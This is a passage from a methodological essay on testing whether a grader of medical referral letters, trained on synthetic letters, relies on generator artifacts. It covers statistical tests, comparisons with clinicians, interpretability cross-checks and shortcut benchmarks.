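The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 9 points. McNemar's exact test for paired results gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.03, which is the chance that 18 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 4. If the developer had used different letters for the two tests, 200 for each, the standard error would have been about 3.8 points and the same loss could easily have been chance.

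A placebo edit, such as deleting an irrelevant sentence, can change the conclusion. Suppose the placebo makes the model get 9 letters wrong that it had right and 5 right that it had wrong, leaving 166 correct. The developer should then compare the two edited versions directly. If the model gets 12 letters right only after the placebo and 6 right only after the ablation, accuracy is 3 points lower after the ablation than after the placebo, and p is about 0.24. The original 5-point loss was probably real, but there is no longer good evidence that the phrase caused it.

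Testing many artifacts on the same letters also makes it more likely that one will appear to matter by chance. Thalhammer and colleagues used the Holm correction, which first multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With five artifacts, a smallest p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.15.

The calculation also assumes that the letters are independent. If 20 doctors wrote 10 letters each, the changes may be similar within one doctor's letters. If those changes have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.1), to 2.9 points, and the confidence interval includes zero. Thalhammer and colleagues tested 4,000 slices from only 91 patients but treated the slices as independent, so their p-values probably understate the uncertainty.

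For the retraining designs, the developer also has to allow for differences between training runs. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the developer trains five graders on each version of the data, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.9 points even with an unlimited test set.

A small set is even less suitable for showing that an artifact does no harm. If 9 letters become wrong and 9 become right, the net loss is zero, but the confidence interval still extends to a loss of about 4 points. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, found no surface feature that separated synthetic from real examples of made-up citations. It did not claim that the two were equivalent, because it had only about 5 to 20 real examples of each type. The hospital should decide in advance what loss it could accept, such as 2 points,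 and check that the whole confidence interval lies below it. If 9% of grades change and the net loss is zero, meeting a 2-point limit takes about 860 letters.

Some developers have too few real cases to test on those alone. *CytoDiff*, a 2025 study of blood-cell images, had as few as 16 real images for some cell types. A purely real test set would have contained only three or four images of these types, so the team added synthetic images to it. The added images make the scores less variable, but the scores no longer measure accuracy on real cases alone.

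### When the experts disagree

The clinician's grade may itself be wrong. Suppose the grade on file is wrong for a share e of letters, at random, and there are only two grades. Then:

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

The measured change in accuracy is therefore, on average, the true change multiplied by 1 − 2e. The developer can estimate e by having two clinicians grade the same letters. If they err independently and equally often, they agree on a share A = (1 − e)² + e² of the letters, which gives 1 − 2e = √(2A − 1). With 75% agreement, the multiplier is 0.71, so a true loss of 5 points shows up as a loss of 3.5 points on average.

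The random variation doesn't shrink with the measured effect. With only two possible grades, every letter whose grade changes still goes from right to wrong or wrong to right, whichever grade is on file. The developer therefore needs about 1 / (2A − 1) times as many letters to detect the same effect, or twice as many with 75% agreement.

Agreement can be much higher. In *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), two trained raters gave the same score to about 91.4% of school writing responses. With only two possible scores, that level of agreement would require about 1.2 times as many cases, but the raters used a five-point scale, so this is only a rough guide. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that LLMs scoring Estonian exams often matched the limit set by disagreement between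 human raters. Near that limit, a grader could improve after an artifact is removed without its measured accuracy rising.

But errors in the experts' grades are unlikely to be random. Clinicians disagree most about borderline letters, where a stock phrase is also most likely to determine the grade. Li and colleagues found that on most of their tasks, classifiers trained on synthetic text were more accurate on texts whose labels people agreed about. If clinicians are evenly split on all 18 letters whose grades changed, the expected change in accuracy is zero, no matter how strongly the grader relies on the phrase. The developer can still detect the reliance by comparing the number of changed grades with the number under the placebo, which doesn't require knowing which grades were right.

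## First disputed point: what if experts use the same feature?

A grader's answer can depend on a feature for good reasons. The stock phrase is unrelated to how ill a patient is, but other features that separate synthetic letters from real ones carry clinical information. A letter may be long because the doctor took a thorough history, or contain more technical terms because the illness is more severe. If the generator writes shorter and vaguer letters than doctors do, the discriminator will learn to use length and vocabulary, which a clinician may rightly consider too.

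One position is that any sensitivity to a feature the discriminator identified is a fault. Matt Gardner and colleagues made a similar argument about language datasets in 2021, that every simple correlation between a single input feature and the correct label is spurious. (*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts this with the causal tradition, in which a correlation is spurious only if it has no direct causal explanation.) The developer can apply this rule without asking clinicians. It also guards against a real risk, since the grader learned from the generator's letters how much weight to give length, and real letters may call for a different weight.

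Under the other position, sensitivity to a feature counts as reliance on an artifact only if experts do not share it. If clinicians also grade a letter as more urgent when it names a particular drug, the hospital wants the grader to do the same. The two positions lead to the same conclusion about the numbered layout, which no clinician would use to judge urgency, but to different conclusions about features that are both marks of the generator and evidence about the patient.

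### Irrelevant and necessary features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that researchers use the word "spurious" for two very different kinds of feature. They separate them with two probabilities:

- **Probability of necessity:** among cases that have the feature and the answer *y*, the chance that the correct answer would change if something else replaced the feature.
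- **Probability of sufficiency:** among cases that lack the feature and have a different answer, the chance that adding the feature would make *y* correct.

A feature is spurious in their sense if it has low sufficiency, meaning that it doesn't settle the answer by itself. The director's name in a film review has low necessity as well as low sufficiency, so it is irrelevant. The word "not" can be necessary without being sufficient. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a sentence about the differential compounding over time, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. But many sentences contain "not" and contradict nothing.

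Drug names in a referral letter can work the same way. Clozapine is an antipsychotic that can dangerously lower a patient's white-cell count, so a sore throat in someone who takes it may be urgent. A sore throat in someone on another drug is usually routine, and so is an ingrown toenail in someone on clozapine. If the generator writes only "antipsychotics", the discriminator will learn that named drugs are a sign of a real letter. Suppose a developer then treats all of the grader's sensitivity to drug names as a fault and removes it. On 100 letters about sore throats, 50 for patients on clozapine and 50 for otherwise identical patients on safer drugs, a sound grader could get all 100 right. A grader that ignores drug names can't tell the two groups apart and gets 50 right.

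Joshi and colleagues found this kind of damage in RoBERTa models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They trained the models on balanced data, then erased features with iterative nullspace projection. Erasing word overlap between the two sentences greatly reduced accuracy on the hardest examples, where overlap is high but the second sentence doesn't follow. Erasing a planted "!!" made little difference. So a loss of accuracy after removal doesn't by itself show that the model was using the feature wrongly.

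The right test also depends on the kind of feature. If the feature is irrelevant, the developer can edit it and expect the same answer. Editing a necessary feature should often change a sound model's answer, so the developer has to keep the feature and vary the rest of the case. A set of letters that all mention clozapine, some urgent and some routine, would expose a grader that had merely learned to mark them all as urgent because of the drug. But the result depends heavily on which letters the developer includes. Joshi and colleagues' RoBERTa model was 56.2% accurate on one test set and 93.6% on another, although both contained pairs of sentences with high word overlap where the second doesn't follow from the first. The harder set used constructions, such as the passive voice, that were rare in training.

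### Comparing models with people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared how sensitive people and preference models are to five features typical of LLM text: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. Preference models judge which of two answers to a question is better. Four of the seven models tested were reward models based on Gemma 2 and Llama 3, all trained on the same preference data. The other three were general LLMs used as evaluators: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

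For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to strengthen the feature, then rewrote them back, following the double-rewrite procedure. Three people compared the two versions of each answer, and the majority decided. Bharadwaj and colleagues then calculated two figures over the N pairs:

skew = (1/N) Σ 1[model prefers the version with more of the feature]

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ | 1[model prefers that version] − 1[human majority prefers it] |

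Here 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Skew is the model's overall tendency to prefer the feature, and it should equal the human skew rather than 50% or zero. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the model and the human majority disagree.

A model can match people's skew and still be miscalibrated. Suppose people and a model each prefer the longer answer in 30 of 100 pairs, but never in the same pair. Their skews are identical, but they disagree on 60 pairs, so miscalibration is 60%. For sycophancy, the reward models' skew was close to the human figure, but miscalibration was 40.6%.

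On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The features had a mean correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's. Miscalibration exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon but was only about 15% for list structure, which people also liked. The models preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time, so a developer who counted every sensitivity as a fault would have ranked list structure as the worst problem, although it was the smallest when the models were compared with people.

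Even so, the 15% overstates how well the models matched people case by case. If people and models each choose the list about 90% of the time, they will disagree on only about 19% of pairs even when their choices are unrelated. For jargon, the models preferred the edited version 47.5% of the time and people 20.9%. Unrelated choices at those rates would produce about 49% disagreement, and the models did no better than that.

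The training data partly explain the models' preferences. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it, but they chose it in only 20.9% of the edited pairs. In ordinary text, jargon may accompany other qualities that people value, while an edited pair isolates it and makes it more noticeable. Past grades on real letters would be a similarly poor guide to what clinicians think of a feature on its own.

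### Training the sensitivity away

Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added the feature to the answer people had rejected, and kept that answer labeled as the worse one. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between model and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on a general benchmark hardly changed.

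The table gives the changes for each feature in percentage points, along with the agreement among the human raters.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) | Rater agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) | 85.7% |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) | 77.3% |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) | 71.9% |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) | 74.1% |
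| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) | 80.7% |

The retraining treated every feature as a fault. Before it, the models favored vagueness, jargon and length much more than people did. Retraining clearly reduced miscalibration for vagueness and jargon, but the fall for length was only 3.4 points and could be chance. Miscalibration rose for list structure and sycophancy, which the models had favored no more than people did. Both increases could also be chance, but they are in the direction one would expect if training had removed a preference that people share.

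The human judgments used as the standard were unreliable for some features. The agreement figure counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so three people choosing at random between two answers would score 75% on average. Raters could also declare a tie, which lowers this chance level a little. Agreement on length and sycophancy was slightly below 75%. Some of the measured disagreement between models and people must therefore come from noise in the human votes.

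Other work on reward models has found clearer signs of overcorrection. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave reward models a mathematics question with a wrong answer and a correct one, and varied the length of the correct answer. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a long correct one. The paper's standard was that length should make no difference when correctness is fixed, which still allows scores to correlate with length overall. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) concedes that people often favour longer answers because they contain more detail, so the right correlation between length and score may not be zero.

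Penalising one feature can also push a model towards another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) penalised length while training a small Llama model. The model's answers got shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem occurred without the penalty. That model was learning to write answers, so the result applies to a grader only by analogy. But a hospital that trained its grader to ignore length should check what the grader uses instead.

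### The same comparison with specialists

Bharadwaj and colleagues' method is more useful to the hospital than their numbers are. Their reward models learned from people's preferences between answers, not from synthetic expert cases, and no discriminator chose the five features. Online workers rated the answers for four of the features. The researchers rated the answers for vagueness themselves, because the questions needed specialist knowledge of language processing, so those raters knew what the study was about.

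In an equivalent study for the hospital, clinicians would grade the same edited letters as the grader, without knowing which feature had changed. Each clinician should see only one version of a letter, because seeing two would draw attention to the difference. Several clinicians should grade each version, and the set should include letters with an irrelevant edit. Several clinicians should also grade some unedited letters, to show how often grades differ when the text is the same.

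The developer then compares the two shifts. If the stock phrase raises the share of urgent grades by 9 percentage points for the grader and 1 point for clinicians, clinicians do not share 8 points of the grader's shift. That estimate may be imprecise. With 200 routine letters, one clinician's grade for each version and about 10% graded urgent, the 95% interval for the clinicians' shift could extend about 6 points either way. More grades per letter would narrow the interval.

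*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. Ten physicians and five LLMs decided whether patients could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed tests or a referral. GPT-4o had changed or removed the patient's gender in some versions of the cases and made the patient sound more emphatic or less certain in others. No physician saw two versions of a case. On cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same, the models' accuracy fell by between 1.3 points (MedGemma) and 14.2 points (a version of DeepSeek-R1), while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points.

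Choosing cases on which physicians were stable makes physicians look steady, so the models' losses are more informative. GPT-4o wrote the edited versions but not the originals, so the models may have reacted to its other changes as well as to gender or tone. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and none was a grader fine-tuned on synthetic letters. The study still shows that the comparison can be done with practising doctors.

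*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found the reverse pattern for a different kind of edit. The study used LLMs to turn written cases into simulated consultations, and then into summaries of what the patient had said. The 36 medical students who served as human raters recommended self-management over 30% more often for the summaries than for the originals, while the LLMs' average recommendations hardly changed. The summaries may have lost clinical details, in which case the students noticed a real difference that the models missed. But the students agreed with one another only slightly about the summaries, so the shift in their recommendations is a weak standard for judging the models.

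### Reading the combinations

Sensitivity and insensitivity can both be errors. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) distinguishes changes that alter a model's answer but not the correct one from changes that alter the correct answer but not the model's. Treating every sensitivity as a fault guards only against the first error. For the hospital, the results of the edits can be read as follows, after subtracting the effect of the irrelevant edit:

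| Grader | Clinicians | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | No change | The grader relies on something clinicians consider irrelevant. This is a fault. |
| Changes | Similar change on the same letters | The grader probably uses legitimate evidence. Removing the feature may do harm. |
| Changes | Same direction, much smaller change | The feature is relevant, but the grader gives it too much weight. |
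| Changes | Opposite direction | The grader has learned the wrong relationship. |
| No change | Changes | The grader may be missing evidence. First check whether the edit removed clinical facts. |
| No change | No change | The test gives no sign of a problem on these letters. |

Researchers have to compare the grader with clinicians letter by letter as well as on average. Both might mark 20% more letters urgent when the drug is named, but the clinicians might do so only in letters about sore throats and the grader only in letters about toenails.

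Even a close match doesn't prove that a sensitivity is justified, because experts can share a bias. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) examined 2,389 English essays by secondary students in Germany and Switzerland. Length explained 24% of the variation in trained raters' scores beyond what the students' English proficiency and other characteristics explained. This could be a bias, or longer essays could show a skill that the proficiency measures missed.

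In a second experiment, 84 trainee teachers graded essays chosen so that length was unrelated to the trained raters' scores. They gave short weak essays an average of 2.33 and long weak essays 1.49. An automated marker that rewarded length would therefore look sound when compared with the trained raters but faulty when compared with the trainees. The trainees might be right, because if trained raters reward length too much, a long essay with the same score as a short one is worse.

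Unlike the essay markers, the hospital can find out what happened to its patients. If patients with longer letters turned out to be sicker than those whose shorter letters recorded the same clinical facts, length was evidence of urgency. If not, the clinicians and the grader were both wrong to treat it as evidence.

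## Second disputed point: what to conclude when the tests disagree

Comparing the grader with clinicians shows whether a sensitivity is a fault, but the developer first has to establish that the grader is sensitive to the feature. Tests for this sometimes give conflicting results. For example, a probe may detect the stock phrase in the grader's activations even though deleting the phrase from letters changes no grades.

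The developer could let a single test decide. People who hold the second view would go by the edits, and those who hold the fifth would go by accuracy on real letters. Or the developer could list possible causes of the disagreement and run a further test to tell them apart. This takes longer, but I think it is safer, because every test has known ways of failing. A majority vote would be worse than either, since two tests that fail for the same reason would outvote one that works.

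### Four common conflicts

| Results | What could produce them | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A probe finds the artifact, but edits don't change the grades | The grader encodes the artifact without using it; the probe detects something else that accompanies it; the edits left part of it in place; another artifact does the same work; opposite effects cancel | Check that the edits worked, look at the changes letter by letter, then remove several artifacts together |
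| Edits change the grades, but accuracy on real cases holds | The artifact is rare in real cases; as many grades become right as become wrong; the test set is too small | Count changed grades and score urgent letters separately |
| Accuracy falls after an ablation, but single edits do nothing | Several artifacts can replace one another; the ablation also removed clinical information | Edit artifacts in combination, and run a placebo ablation of the same size |
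| Attributions overlap, but erasure changes nothing | The attributions are a false alarm; the grader uses a nonlinear trace that erasure left behind; another artifact does the same work | Edit the text, and compute attributions for a grader known to ignore the artifact |

A successful probe and ineffective edits often don't conflict, because models encode many features they don't use. The probe may also be detecting the wrong thing. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. A probe for the stock phrase might instead detect a formal tone, which would remain after the phrase was gone.

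Edits and real-case accuracy can also both be right, since a grader can rely on a phrase that doctors rarely use.

An ablation can lower accuracy simply by damaging the model. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) built a program that searches for shortcuts in text classifiers and tests each shortcut with LLM-written edits. When they used LEACE to erase the shortcuts they had confirmed in BERT, its accuracy on an ordinary test set fell by about 15 percentage points, and it became no more robust.

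When attributions flag a phrase but erasure doesn't change the grades, the developer can again cross-check the erasure by deleting the phrase from the text. If the grades still don't change, the attributions may be a false alarm, or the model may be relying on another artifact when the phrase is missing.

### Redundant artifacts

Suppose the generator puts the stock phrase in urgent letters and also tends to open them with the patient's age. One grader might treat either artifact as a sign of urgency, and another might use only the opening. The table gives the probability of "urgent" that each grader would assign to a routine letter with both artifacts.

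| Edit | Grader that accepts either artifact | Grader that uses only the opening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Delete the phrase | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Delete the opening | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Delete both | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Deleting the phrase alone has no effect on either grader, and deleting both artifacts has the same effect on both. To measure reliance on the phrase, the developer has to delete the opening first and then the phrase. Deleting the phrase at that point lowers the probability by 0.8 for the first grader and does not change it for the other.

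Ravuru and Srivastava found a case like this in a BERT model that detects toxic comments. Removing interjections together with other suspicious features lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 24.3 points, but removing interjections alone had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.068). The interjections may be redundant with the other features, or they may hardly matter. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the 24.3 points are only an upper limit on what the interjections contribute, because the joint edits also removed any insults in the same comments.

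Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten artifacts have 1,024 combinations. A more practical plan uses 22 versions of each letter: the original, ten with one artifact removed, one with all ten removed, and ten with only one artifact restored. Restoring artifacts one at a time identifies any that is enough by itself to affect the model, while removing them one at a time identifies those that work only in combination.

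The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that reducing a model's use of one shortcut can increase its dependence on others. The hospital should therefore test the opening again after retraining a grader to ignore the phrase.

### Effects that cancel

Averaging urgent and routine letters separately exposed the cancelling effects of the numbered layout, but effects can also cancel within each grade. Suppose the generator used the phrase mostly in urgent letters to cardiologists and mostly in routine letters to dermatologists. A grader that learned both links might raise its probability of "urgent" by 0.3 when the phrase appears in a cardiology letter and lower it by 0.3 when the phrase appears in a dermatology letter. If each grade contains equal numbers of cardiology and dermatology letters, the average effect is zero for both grades.

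The developer can instead average the size of each change and ignore its direction, which gives 0.3. Random variation also adds to this figure, so it needs a placebo for comparison. If an irrelevant closing sentence shifts the output by an average of 0.04 by the same measure, the phrase clearly matters. Reading the letters with the largest changes may then show that specialty determines the direction.

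This problem also arises in real cases. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which measures how concepts in a question affect an LLM's answer, notes that the direction of an effect can vary with the details of the question. The rule in *UNMASK* would miss such effects, because it counts a feature as used only if removing it lowers the average probability of the associated label.

### Checking the tests on graders with known reliance

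The developer can find out how far to trust each test by running it on graders built for the purpose:

1. Train 20 graders on letters in which a planted artifact goes with urgency.
2. Train 20 more on the same letters with the artifact added at random, equally often in both grades.
3. Confirm the difference on new letters in which the artifact goes with routine cases instead. Accuracy should fall sharply for the first 20 graders and hardly at all for the rest.
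4. Run every test on all 40 graders, without knowing which is which.
5. Count how often each test flags a grader that relies on the artifact, and how often it flags one that doesn't.

The third step is necessary because a model trained on an artifact may not rely on it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the answer in the data from those that influence the model, and judges explanations only against the features that influence the model. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) applies a similar idea to the reasons LLMs give for their answers, by altering models so that they should reach the same answer for different reasons.

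These controls also help to interpret a disagreement. Suppose attributions flag the artifact but edits don't in 2 of the 20 control graders that rely on it and in 8 of the 20 that don't. If the developer initially thought there was a 30% chance that the hospital's grader relies on the phrase, seeing the same disagreement for that grader lowers the chance to about 10%. This estimate is rough because the counts are small. For example, if a test wrongly flags 3 of 20 graders, the 95% interval for its true rate of wrong flags runs from 3% to 38%.

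Adebayo and colleagues used such controls for the hospital tags on X-rays, and measured detection and false alarms separately. Attributions often highlighted the tag in models that did not rely on it. A method that scored named concepts was less prone to these false alarms, but it could find the tag only if someone had named it. It also had trouble detecting a blurred background, even when that was named.

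Real features can also serve as negative controls. Ravuru and Srivastava's program found words such as "brilliant" and "terrible" that predicted the sentiment of film reviews. Because these words express the sentiment BERT is meant to judge, they expected its predictions to stay the same after edits that removed the words but kept the sentiment. None of the 13 features they could test produced a significant change. This suggests a low rate of false alarms, though the evidence comes from a single training run for each of two datasets.

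### Planted shortcuts in text classifiers

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted seven kinds of shortcut in restaurant reviews, online comments labelled for emotion, and beer reviews. For example, they added the word "honestly" to none of the one-star restaurant reviews, 25% of the two-star, 50% of the three-star, 75% of the four-star and all of the five-star ones. They then tested each model on two sets of reviews, one with the same pattern and one with the pattern reversed. The drop in score from the first set to the second indicates how much the model relies on the shortcut.

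The table gives the fall in macro-F1, in points out of 100. The first five rows cover emotions and the last two cover beer. The last column covers three methods designed to resist shortcuts.

| Shortcut | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Robust methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" | 48.1 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 22.9 | 15.0–45.0 |
| Any of 15 similar phrases | 33.7 | 8.4 | 2.3 | 19.1 | 16.0–44.8 |
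| A country or a city | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1–34.6 |
| Formal or casual style | 49.1 | 35.9 | 35.6 | 31.5 | 18.5–49.0 |
| Shakespeare's or Hemingway's style | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 | 23.2–42.6 |
| Mention of aroma or appearance | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 6.0–18.8 |
| Matching opinion of the aroma | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 | 16.5–22.2 |

(For formal or casual style, the paper prints a fall of 36.7 points for Llama 2 13B, but the two scores it gives differ by 35.6.)

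The results for style matter most to the hospital, because a generator's artifacts are often stylistic. In the emotion task, all three Llama models barely relied on countries and cities but lost more than 30 points when the link between style and label was reversed. The effect depends on the task, since Llama 2 7B lost only 3.0 points for formal or casual style on restaurant reviews. Larger models did not reliably do better. When the cue in restaurant reviews was the word "honestly", Llama 2 13B lost 56.2 points and the smaller BERT lost 31.0.

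Zhou and colleagues also weakened shortcuts by planting them less often, and the models' losses usually shrank. The hospital could do the same to find the weakest reliance that each of its tests can detect. On 100 restaurant reviews, SHAP gave "honestly" an average score of 1.58 towards five stars in BERT with the shortcut at full strength and 0.53 at 80%, while other words scored about zero. The attributions therefore followed the strength of the shortcut, but this analysis can't provide a false-alarm rate because it included no model that ignored the word.

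### Methods scored against measured effects

Benchmarks can also test whether a method gets the size of an effect right. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keeping everything else the same. The originals and rewrites total 15,089 texts. The measured effect is the change in a model's output between two versions of a review, and a method's error is the distance between its prediction and that effect. Scoring each review separately prevents opposite effects from canceling out.

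The simple baseline was the best method overall. To estimate the effect of bad food, it compares the model's output for a review with its output for another customer's review that has bad food and matches on the other three aspects. Iterative nullspace projection tied with it at predicting the direction of effects, but most of the more elaborate methods did worse. Abraham and colleagues used BERT for their main comparison. Later work found that, on these reviews, LLM-written counterfactuals did better than matching.

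That ranking reversed on a newer benchmark, *LIBERTy*. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) wrote explicit rules for how concepts affect one another, such as how a disease produces symptoms, and had GPT-4o turn the resulting values into text. To create a counterfactual, they changed one concept, used the rules to update any others that depend on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same fictional author and outline. They tested explanations of five models on symptom descriptions, job applications, and interviews with nurses about workplace violence.

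| Method | Error, all three datasets | Error, symptoms only | Effects in the right order, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by a fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.36 | 75% |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70% |
| Matching by general text similarity | 0.49 | 0.46 | 69% |
| LLM-written counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.67 | 36% |
| LEACE erasure | not tested | 0.65 | 46% |

An error of zero is perfect, and guessing should put about half of the effects in the right order. Matching came closest to the measured effects when a model already fine-tuned on the task judged which texts were similar. LEACE and LLM-written counterfactuals had about the same error on the one dataset where both were tested. LEACE's overall average error is higher, at 0.65 versus 0.55, but the two averages cover different datasets.

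Toker and colleagues suggest that LLMs did well on *CEBaB* because they imitate how people edit short reviews, whereas *LIBERTy* measures what happens when the underlying facts change. To measure reliance on an artifact, the hospital needs to know the effect of changing the artifact with everything else fixed. That is closer to *CEBaB*'s edits, so the poor result for LLM-written counterfactuals in *LIBERTy* is a good reason to add matching as a cross-check, but not a strong reason to give up editing the letters. For each letter with the phrase, the developer would find the most similar letter without it and compare the grades. Matching needs a good supply of real letters with the phrase, and only 2% of real letters have it.

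### Whether planted artifacts are realistic

Planted words are easier to find than most of a generator's artifacts, which may be numerous, individually weak and mixed with clinical content. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) observes that sparse autoencoders have shown promise mainly when the misleading features are simple, and often fail on data unlike their training data. Detection rates from planted words are therefore probably too optimistic for the hospital's purposes.

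The planted styles in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark are more realistic, and an LLM rewrote the reviews to add them. But the Shakespeare and Hemingway styles differ far more than an urgent and a routine letter from the same generator would. The rewriting may also have changed the correct rating of some middling reviews.

A better control would use the traces that real generators leave. For one set of graders, one LLM writes 80% of the urgent letters and a second LLM writes 80% of the routine ones. For the other set, a coin toss decides which LLM writes each letter. The developer doesn't have to specify the artifacts, and can vary the 80% to make the link between LLM and urgency stronger or weaker. The security-label experiment described under the fifth view used a similar contrast.

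### What the discriminator missed

The developer can test for a particular artifact only after identifying it, which here is done with the discriminator. If the discriminator relies on the numbered layout and misses the stock phrase, as in the invented case, the developer can remove the headings and retrain the discriminator, which would then find the phrase. The developer can repeat this with each new feature until a new discriminator does no better than guessing.

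Even then, misleading cues can remain. Suppose 30% of real letters in each grade mention the patient's job. Overall, 30% of synthetic letters do too, but the rate is 55% for urgent letters and 5% for routine ones. A discriminator using only this feature is 50% accurate, because the feature is equally common in both sources. A grader using it is 75% accurate on synthetic letters and 50% accurate on real ones. The remedy is to train a separate discriminator for each grade, which requires real letters with known grades. Among urgent letters, the feature distinguishes synthetic from real with 62.5% accuracy.

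The developer can also search for cues without a discriminator. In *UNMASK*, an LLM reads training examples and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. For a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the LLM proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty programs left 172, and statistical tests selected 10 of these. Edits confirmed that BERT used 9 of the 10 and RoBERTa used 6.

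This search can also miss patterns. Programs of this kind can't express topic or style. The toxicity search missed the words "male" and "female", although it found terms for six of the eight groups the dataset's creators had marked. In one collection of instruction-following examples, none of 95 proposed patterns passed the statistical tests. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this could mean either that the data had no misleading patterns or that the programs couldn't express them.

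Overall accuracy on real expert cases doesn't depend on any list of artifacts, so it can reveal harm from a cue that nobody has found. Restyling whole letters can also reveal reliance on features that nobody has named. Neither test shows which feature is responsible.

### Many features, several training runs

Testing more features produces more false alarms. If the grader relies on none of 20 features and the developer tests each independently at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. *UNMASK* has 172 patterns and three possible answers, which make 516 combinations, so about 26 would pass at that level by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the same warning about testing 512 interventions on a model's internal features.

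Ravuru and Srivastava used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the features that pass. The developer sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / m

The k features with the smallest p-values then pass. Suppose five features have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.039 and 0.30. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so four features pass. Only two pass under the stricter Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one false finding. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for choosing which features to investigate, and Holm is better for a final claim that the grader relies on a particular feature. Ravuru and Srivastava also required each pattern to pass again on held-out examples.

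A feature that fails a test may still affect the model's predictions. One pattern in *UNMASK*, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, shifted predictions by 7.4 points on average, a larger shift than two of the patterns that passed for BERT produced. Yet it failed for both models in every training run. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong pattern in the data need not affect the model. But only 1% of the relevant examples contained the pattern, so the test may have had too few examples to detect the effect.

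The developer also needs several training runs, each with a different random seed, because two graders trained on the same letters may rely on different cues. Some results change more between runs than others. Ravuru and Srivastava reached the same conclusions about all ten sentence patterns in three runs. But on a test set where overlapping words are misleading, the accuracy of one set of BERT models trained to avoid shortcuts had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across three runs.

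Testing one grader on thousands of letters gives information about only that grader, so it doesn't replace further runs. If none of five graders relies on the phrase, up to 45% of all such graders could still rely on it, at 95% confidence. If none of 20 does, the limit falls to 14%.
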